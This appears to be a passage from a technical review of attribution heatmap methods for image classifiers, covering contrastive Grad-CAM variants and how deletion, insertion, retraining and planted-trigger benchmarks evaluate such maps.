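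Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an extreme case in the final layer. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) shows that the derivative of the usual training loss with respect to a logit is the class's probability minus its target value. These derivatives sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent does not change the average of the classes' final weights. Two similar classes can still share a lot of evidence. Gairola and colleagues suggest training the final layer with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, which penalises raising all the logits together. This made the maps more specific to their class across many networks and attribution methods. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) keeps the softmax for choosing the label and computes the heatmap from a second branch of outputs.

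Probabilities have the opposite weakness, because $p_t(1-p_t)$ is almost zero when the classifier is nearly certain. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) gives an example of each problem. In a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, the logit-based Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog, while the probability-based map did not. In a photograph that the network labelled "axolotl" with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, the probability-based map failed to highlight the animal.

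Cai's solution is to explain the sum of the logit and the logarithm of the probability. If $E_k$ is the logit map for class $k$, the new map is

$$E_t + \sum_{k \neq t} p_k\,(E_t - E_k)$$

For the axolotl, the sum is nearly zero, which leaves only the plain logit map, with no contrast. Computing the bracket directly from the logits would keep the contrast in this case too.

Advice conflicts on whether to use logits or probabilities. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but suggest logits for methods such as Grad-CAM that suffer from vanishing gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) recommends nearly the reverse, with probabilities for the Grad-CAM family and logits for integrated gradients and its relatives. It also reports that the difference shrinks as the number of classes grows. It seems better to choose according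 to the question being asked, using the logit to find all the evidence for a husky and the probability to find why the model preferred "husky" to the other classes.

### Weighted contrast

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, turned the bracket into a general method. It takes the logit map for the target class and subtracts the $\alpha_s$-weighted mean of the other classes' maps. They prove that for gradient methods this is equivalent to explaining $p_t$, so a single backward pass is enough.

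Their main example is a photograph of a seabird, which the network gave a probability of 0.731 of being a "northern fulmar" and 0.221 of being a "black-footed albatross". They blurred every area with a negative score for "albatross", which should have raised that probability. With the ordinary Grad-CAM map, it fell to 0.013 because most of the bird was left unblurred, and its features supported "fulmar" even more than "albatross". With weighted contrast, the probability of "albatross" rose to 0.835 and that of "fulmar" fell to 0.002.

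Wang and Wang repeated the test on datasets of birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars, using images where the second class had a probability above 0.1. Weighted contrast did better than the logit map in every comparison. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility Review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the bird experiment with their own code. The table gives the Grad-CAM results with blur as the filler. Each figure is the class's share of the combined probability of the top two classes. This share should rise when only positive areas remain and fall when only negative areas remain.

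| Class explained | Intact image | Positive areas kept: logit map | Positive areas kept: weighted | Negative areas kept: logit map | Negative areas kept: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top class, original | 0.710 | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.440 | 0.248 |
| Top class, reproduction | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second class, original | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Second class, reproduction | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

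The reproduction's numbers match the original's well, but its heatmaps have much larger negative areas, presumably because the original paper doesn't explain how its maps were drawn. Eriksson and colleagues also found a faulty equation, a wrong setting in another experiment and a wrong species label on the seabird photograph. None of these problems undermines the main result.

They consider that result unsurprising, since the method follows the gradient of the probability and the test measures the same probability. That is fair, but a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and blurring half a bird is a much larger change, so the method could still have failed.

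The advantage also depends on the second class having a substantial probability. On images where that probability was below 0.1, keeping the positive areas gave the top class a probability of 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with weighted contrast. Eriksson and colleagues think the maps of many improbable classes cancel out when averaged, which leaves little to subtract. On vision transformers, most of their Grad-CAM maps were nonsense with or without the contrast. Maps that traced attention back to the input patches worked better, and separated the rice from the noodles in a photograph of a meal.

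### Other ways to choose the rivals

Instead of weighting the other classes by probability, one can subtract their unweighted mean or only the strongest competing class. Subtracting the mean barely changes the map. If the final weights of all $C$ classes average zero, the mean of the others is $-1/(C-1)$ times the target's weights, so subtracting it multiplies the map by $C/(C-1)$, or about 1.001 for 1,000 classes. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) found in *DiffGradCAM* that mean-contrast maps were practically identical to Grad-CAM maps on four ImageNet networks.

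The plain mean is useful against tampering, though. Piland and colleagues fine-tuned the networks so that the Grad-CAM maps highlighted the edges of the image. On ResNet-50, this changed the ordinary maps by a mean squared difference of 0.232 and the mean-contrast maps by only 0.057. The protection worked on three of the four networks. It may come partly from the subtraction, which removes any pattern that the tampering adds to all the logits.

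Subtracting only the strongest rival makes the maps for the top two classes exact negatives of each other and ignores the third class. In one of Wang and Wang's photographs, only weighted contrast showed that the bird's head supported the third class, "shiny cowbird", even more than the top class, "groove-billed ani".

### Does the map change with the label?

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested whether attribution maps depend on the class at all. They sampled 1,000 images per network, kept those with a correct prediction, and made one map for the top class and one for the second. They then measured how far the highest-scoring 5% of pixels overlapped. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%. These are the results on ImageNet:

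| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AblationCAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| ScoreCAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

On the second dataset, CIFAR-100, they report results only for DenseNet, which they retrained five times. Every method passed each time. But DenseNet's good results depend on the layer. When they used a normalisation layer just before the classifier instead of the last convolutional layer, only ScoreCAM and CASE still passed on ImageNet.

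The pass mark is lenient, since two random maps would overlap by about 5% and pass easily. Failing doesn't always indicate a fault, because if the classifier recognises both huskies and wolves by the face, two correct logit maps should both highlight the face. Maps for classes that refer to different things should overlap less. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), a network gave a photograph of a sundae a probability of 0.47 for "ice cream" and 0.44 for "chocolate sauce", and the smallest sets of pixels sufficient for each class covered visibly different regions.

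CASE, the method that Williamson and colleagues propose, works as follows:

1. Use a validation set to find the classes that the network most often confuses with the target. Three are usually enough.
2. Compute the gradient $\gamma$ of the target logit with respect to the last convolutional layer, and the mean gradient $\bar\gamma$ of the confused classes' logits.
3. Remove the part of $\gamma$ that lies along $\bar\gamma$:

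$$\gamma^{\perp} = \gamma - \frac{\gamma \cdot \bar\gamma}{\lVert \bar\gamma \rVert^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

4. Multiply the result by the layer's activations and keep the positive values as the map.

This differs from subtracting the rivals' gradient. Suppose the network has two features, and the husky logit has a gradient of (2, 1):

| Wolf gradient | Husky minus wolf | CASE |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
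| (0, −1) | (2, 2) | (2, 0) |

In the first row, CASE drops a feature that still favours "husky" over "wolf". In the second, it drops a feature that raises the husky logit and lowers the wolf logit, though a contrastive map should show such evidence. Projection removes whatever lies along the rivals' gradient, even where the two gradients have opposite signs.

Williamson and colleagues also measured how much the probability dropped when they removed the highest-scoring pixels. CASE did about as well as Grad-CAM on all four networks (on ResNet, for example, the drops were 0.141 and 0.136). On VGG, LayerCAM and ScoreCAM did significantly better than CASE. This test doesn't measure whether the rival class gained probability, so it is weak evidence of the quality of the contrast.

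### Several plausible classes

An earlier method, CWOX, explains all the top classes together. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph with a cello on the right and a guitar on the left. The network's probabilities were 0.839 for "cello", 0.081 for "acoustic guitar", 0.036 for "banjo", 0.021 for "violin" and 0.008 for "electric guitar". In the map for "cello", weighted contrast would give "acoustic guitar" half the weight and "violin" only 13%, although "violin" is the class that competes with "cello" for the same object.

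CWOX first groups classes that often appear together among the network's top predictions. It then contrasts the groups with each other, and finally the classes within each group. For the photograph, it separated the left side from the right, then highlighted the bottom of the cello's body for "cello" and the middle of the strings for "violin".

In a user study, 60 postgraduates, divided between three methods, tried to match two heatmaps with two labels. Accuracy was 83% with CWOX and 45% with a separate map for each class. Guessing would get about 50%, so the separate maps did not help participants tell the classes apart.

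### Combining both contrasts

A class contrast changes the question about the output, from "How strong is husky?" to "How far is husky ahead of wolf?" A second input changes what the image is compared with. The two choices are independent, and a score can use both. For inputs A and B and classes $t$ and $s$, the combined score is

$$m_i = \big[S_t(A) - S_s(A)\big] - \big[S_t(B) - S_s(B)\big]$$

In the husky photograph, the husky logit is 3 and the wolf logit is 2. Covering the ears lowers both by 1, so the combined score for the ears is (3 − 2) − (2 − 1) = 0, which means they contribute nothing to the husky logit's lead. This can't be inferred from the lead or the drop in the husky logit alone. Covering the eyes lowers only the husky logit, so their combined score is (3 − 2) − (2 − 2) = 1.

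Integrated gradients can also attribute the difference between two class logits. The resulting scores equal the map for one logit minus the map for the other. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) apply this to concepts instead of patches. For each class, they extract ten recurring visual features from the network's activations and use the absence of all ten as the reference input.

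The network often confused "beagle" with "English foxhound". When these two classes were contrasted, several important concepts largely cancelled out because they raised both logits, and one concept extracted for "beagle" favoured "English foxhound". The network confused "beagle" with "Rhodesian ridgeback" less often, and in that contrast more of the concepts clearly favoured "beagle".

Visser and colleagues also report each concept's effect on the two logits separately. This shows shared evidence, which a contrastive score hides just as a magpie reference hides the crow's head. The husky's ears would appear as +1 for "husky" and +1 for "wolf", while a patch of empty sky that affects neither logit would appear as two zeros.

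## How the scores fare when they are tested

To check an attribution map directly, we would need to know how much each patch matters to the classifier, and if we knew that, we wouldn't need the map. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues call this a paradox in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. Comparing the map with object outlines drawn by people doesn't resolve it, because a classifier may rely on the road around a car rather than the car itself.

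Full knowledge of the classifier wouldn't determine a single correct attribution map. Even for a function as simple as $x_1 x_2$, occlusion and integrated gradients give different scores, and each correctly measures something different. Researchers therefore usually test maps indirectly, by altering the high-scoring parts of the image and observing how the output changes.

### The filler in the test

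The deletion and insertion tests need a filler, so they compare the photograph with their own reference input. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tried eleven fillers. Five were plain colours, such as zero or the dataset's average, and two were kinds of noise. Two shuffled the image's own pixels, and two scrambled its frequencies.

In a deletion test of over 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50, the ranking of the methods changed a lot with the filler. A researcher could therefore choose a filler that favours a particular method. The insertion test ranked the methods much more consistently.

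At each step of the tests, Picard and colleagues used the network's own features to measure how far the altered image was from the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far out of distribution, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal. The insertion test starts with only filler, so it mostly rewards maps that quickly bring the image close to what the classifier was trained on. This explains why the ranking is consistent, so its consistency is little evidence that it is right.

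Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, as in the main CAAP results, doesn't help, because rankings by this difference were also unstable when twelve methods were tested with ten fillers.

### A linear model

The same thing happens in a linear model, where one can work out the best map exactly. Let $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x_j + b$ for an image of $d$ pixels, and suppose that replacing pixel $j$ lowers the output by $c_j$ on average. An attribution map puts the pixels in some order $u_1, \dots, u_d$. Adding up the output after each deletion gives

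$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big(f(x) - \sum_{k=1}^{i} c_{u_k}\Big) = d\,f(x) - \sum_{k=1}^{d} (d-k+1)\,c_{u_k}$$

The first pixel removed counts $d$ times and the last one only once, so the total is smallest when the pixels with the largest $c_j$ go first. What $c_j$ is depends on the filler:

- If the filler is zero, $c_j = w_j x_j$. Occlusion with zero, integrated gradients with a zero reference and RISE all produce this order.
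- If the test subtracts random noise between 0 and 1 from each pixel, $c_j = \tfrac{1}{2} w_j$, and the plain gradient (with its sign) is best.
- If such noise replaces the pixel instead, $c_j = w_j (x_j - \tfrac{1}{2})$. This is the order from integrated gradients averaged over a black and a white reference.

The first two cases are corrected versions of examples from Picard and colleagues, who add the noise instead of subtracting it. Adding it raises the output wherever the weight is positive, so the gradient's order would be the worst possible, not the best. Their conclusion that the filler determines the winner still holds.

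Three pixels are enough to see it. Let $x = (0.1, 0.6, 1)$ and $w = (4, 3, 1)$, with $b = 0$. The table gives the deletion total, where lower is better:

| Map orders pixels by | Removal order | Zero filler | Noise subtracted | Noise as replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_j x_j$ | 2, 3, 1 | **1.8** | 2.1 | 9.3 |
| $w_j$ | 1, 2, 3 | 3.8 | **0.1** | 13.3 |
| $w_j (x_j - \tfrac{1}{2})$ | 3, 2, 1 | 2.6 | 3.1 | **9.1** |

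Each map does best in one column. In general, a filler with value $r_j$ gives $c_j = w_j (x_j - r_j)$, which is the occlusion score with the same filler. On a linear model, a score therefore always does best when the test uses the same reference. Deep networks need not follow this rule exactly, but the effect can be large, as it was when Schut and colleagues changed the test's filler from black to white.

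### What a filler should do

Picard and colleagues propose that a filler should remove information, which they measure by the fall in the logits, and keep the image close to the training data. None of the usual fillers did well on both criteria. Those that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data. Most plain fillers weren't neutral, since ResNet-50 confidently assigned a class to an image made only of that filler.

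They also argue that the filler should not depend on the photograph. This rules out inpainting, which can restore the evidence that the test removes. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, an inpainter would add to that evidence by replacing the dog with more snow.

Their own solution is to make a filler for each classifier. An optimiser adjusts an image until the activations just before the final layer are close to zero, so the logits come only from that layer's constants. To keep the image fairly natural, the optimiser gives it the average frequency content of the dataset. This filler offered a better trade-off than the others.

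In a linear model, however, occlusion with this filler would still score best on a test that uses the same filler. Each network also has its own filler, so two networks are compared on different tests.

 

### Training the classifier on missing patches

Altered images are no longer out of distribution if the classifier has trained on similar ones. ROAR (remove and retrain), an early test based on this idea, deletes the highest-scoring pixels from every image in the dataset and trains a new network on what is left. If the scores are good, the new network should have little to learn from. Many popular methods did no better than random scores.

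Cai and colleagues trace much of this result to negative scores. In a photograph of a kite (the bird), they removed the 90% of pixels that integrated gradients scored highest. The remaining pixels had negative scores but still outlined the bird, and a new network can learn from that outline. Keeping the top pixels instead of removing them gave over 20% higher accuracy, which suggests that integrated gradients had found useful pixels.

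Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, use a single fine-tuned network for all attribution methods. Their in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) works as follows:

1. Divide each image into 16 patches. Fine-tune the classifier with one random patch set to zero in half of the training images.
2. Delete each patch of a test image in turn and record the drop in the target class's logit.
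3. Add up the attribution scores within each patch, and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the drops.
4. Average the correlation over all test images. A value of 1 means the two orders always agree.

The position of the missing patch is random, so it gives no information about the class. Fine-tuning raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 76.9%. When the patch whose removal lowers accuracy most was missing, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 41.9% to 54.0%.

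The table compares IDSDS with the same test on the original network and with an ordinary deletion test in 32 steps. Higher is better in all columns.

| Method on ResNet-50 | Deletion in steps | One patch, original network | IDSDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| RISE, zero filler | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| RISE, noise filler | 0.412 | 0.119 | 0.065 |
| Integrated gradients, noise reference | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
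| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| Gradient magnitude | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.127 |

RISE does much better than integrated gradients on the ordinary test but worse on IDSDS. The IDSDS ranking hardly depends on the filler, as the rankings with noise and blur had correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 with the ranking for zero. Integrated gradients did better with a noise reference than with zero, although the test used zero, so using the same reference as the test is not always an advantage in a deep network.

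These results are directly relevant to two-reference scores, but the drops in the second step are themselves occlusion scores, so occlusion with the same patches and filler would get a perfect 1 on the fine-tuned network. IDSDS therefore measures how well other methods predict occlusion, not whether occlusion is the right standard. For example, a method scores lower if it credits both of a bird's identical wings.

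Hesse and colleagues accept single deletions as a necessary simplification. The best result supports the idea that interactions between patches cause much of the disagreement. BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions, scored 0.797, while the methods on ResNet-50 scored at most 0.255. BagNet's accuracy was lower, at 68.4%. With 64 patches instead of 16, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06.

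### Planted triggers

Researchers can also plant the evidence in the images themselves, so that they know where it is. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) train a classifier on a dataset in which some images have a watermark and a false label. The classifier learns to output the false label for up to 100% of images with the watermark.

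The test makes an attribution map for the false label and replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the matching pixels from the clean photograph. The clean photograph is an unusually good filler because it differs from the altered one only in the watermark. If the map is good, the false label disappears after a few replacements. A second measure, trigger recall, is the share of the watermark that the highest-scoring pixels cover.

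Yang and colleagues tested nine methods on ImageNet, small photographs and traffic signs, and report the results mostly as curves. Methods based on gradients or integrated gradients generally did better than Grad-CAM and the related FullGrad. Gradients did best on the small photographs, while the integrated gradients family did best on the traffic signs and was more consistent across datasets. More visible watermarks were not easier to locate.

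The paper also tests explaining a class contrast instead of a single output. For methods related to integrated gradients, this worked about as well as the standard set-up. The paper contradicts itself on Grad-CAM, describing the contrast as worse in one place and competitive in another.

The benchmark leaves out occlusion and LIME, which Yang and colleagues consider unreliable and slow, so its findings on two-reference scores cover only integrated gradients and its variants. A watermark is also an easy test, because it decides the label by itself. A classifier that needs both an eye and a beak would be a harder one.

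### The right output by another route

A classifier can also give the right output for an altered image while using different features from those it used for the photograph. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this pathway rerouting. To provoke it, they optimised maps directly for the insertion test, then checked what happened inside the network:

1. Run the classifier on the intact photograph and switch off channels in the last feature block, always choosing the one whose loss hurts the class probability most. Stop when the probability has halved.
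2. Repeat the insertion test with these channels switched off.
3. Divide the new insertion area by the original one. A high ratio means the map's success hardly depends on the features behind the original prediction.

The results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet were as follows:

| Map | Insertion | Deletion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for insertion | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |
| Optimised, with activations constrained | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 |
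| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.154 | 0.065 | – |

The optimised map has by far the best insertion area, yet it keeps 82% of that area when the channels that mattered most for the photograph are switched off. Switching off the same number of random channels changed almost nothing for any method, so the other methods' low ratios are not just a result of damaging the network. On convolutional networks, the optimiser could also start from a black image, without using a photograph, and produce the requested class in 93% to 100% of cases.

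The second row uses a filter that blocks any optimisation step that would move an activation further from its value on the photograph. The filter removed most of the rerouting but also most of the gain in insertion.

The results are fairly good for two-reference scores. RISE had the lowest ratio in the main comparison, so the failure is in the optimised maps rather than in existing methods. The main comparison gives no ratio for integrated gradients because that method's insertion area is so low. On ImageNet, it had the worst insertion area and the best deletion area of all the methods, probably because removing scattered pixels quickly disrupts an object, while adding them doesn't make the object recognisable.

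The check examines only one layer, and switching channels off may itself create unnatural activations. On a vision transformer, a version of the check that masks tokens gave the optimised map a ratio of 0.453, slightly below the 0.467 of an established method. Zhang and McMillan therefore use the ratio to compare methods and do not set a threshold for a good map.

### Training on the test

In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train a separate network, AHA, to produce maps that do well on the deletion and insertion tests. Training requires gradients, which sorting pixels by score doesn't provide, so they replace the sorting with a smooth approximation. They also score whole regions on a grid of varying size and penalise isolated peaks, which makes it harder for the network to exploit the kind of pixel patterns that the unconstrained optimiser found.

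On a vision transformer, AHA had a deletion area of 0.14 and an insertion area of 0.61, averaged over black, grey and blurred fillers. Integrated gradients had 0.19 and 0.55. TIS, which removes sets of tokens and was not trained on the tests, had 0.14 and 0.64. AHA beat TIS on both measures only after three further optimisation steps on each photograph, which brought its scores to 0.12 and 0.65. AHA's main advantage is speed. Without those steps, it takes 0.016 seconds per map, compared with 1.2 seconds for TIS.

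AHA also did well on tests it was not trained on. On ROAD, a deletion test with a less revealing filler, it beat TIS by 0.555 to 0.543. Its maps also overlapped with object outlines better than TIS's did. But because ROAD is a deletion test, a check for rerouting would have been more informative.

A method that learns its maps in advance can miss later changes to the classifier, as one experiment showed. Schinagl and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier with a white circle in every training photograph of sunglasses, and the classifier came to rely on the circle. AHA had been trained on the original classifier, and its first map highlighted ordinary features of sunglasses. The circle became prominent only after further optimisation steps with the altered classifier. Occlusion avoids this problem because it runs the classifier under study each time.

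### Grains of rock

*Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (Wood, Karakuş and Eyüpoğlu, 2026) shows what these problems mean in practice for a vision transformer that identifies mineral grains in thin slices of rock. The model receives two microscope images of each grain, one in plane-polarised light and one in cross-polarised light. It labelled 62% of 105,802 grains correctly.

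Five attribution procedures gave different maps for the same correct predictions. For one quartz grain, the maps from two procedures concentrated on the grain in cross-polarised light but not in plane-polarised light. In both published examples, the maps focused on the grain only in the image where it stood out most from its surroundings. Such a map looks convincing to a geologist, whether or not the classifier relied on the grain.

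Wood and colleagues then ran a deletion test on 30 other grains, using each image's average colour as the filler and random orders for comparison. The random orders scored 0.145 in plane-polarised light and 0.183 in cross-polarised light, where higher is better. The five procedures' scores differed from these by −0.043 to 0.057. Four of the ten differences looked significant on their own, but none did after correction for the 41 comparisons in the analysis. The sample was too small to tell whether any of the maps was better than random.

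The five procedures use gradients or attention weights, so none of them is a two-reference score. The same study also includes a very coarse form of occlusion, which replaces one entire microscope image with the average colour. Across 706 correctly classified grains, replacing the plane-polarised image lowered the class probability by 0.28 on average, and replacing the cross-polarised image lowered it by 0.42. For the three quartz categories, replacing the plane-polarised image had the larger effect, even though geologists identify polycrystalline quartz by features that appear in cross-polarised light. These differences were only 0.03 to 0.05, and the surviving data did not allow confidence intervals.
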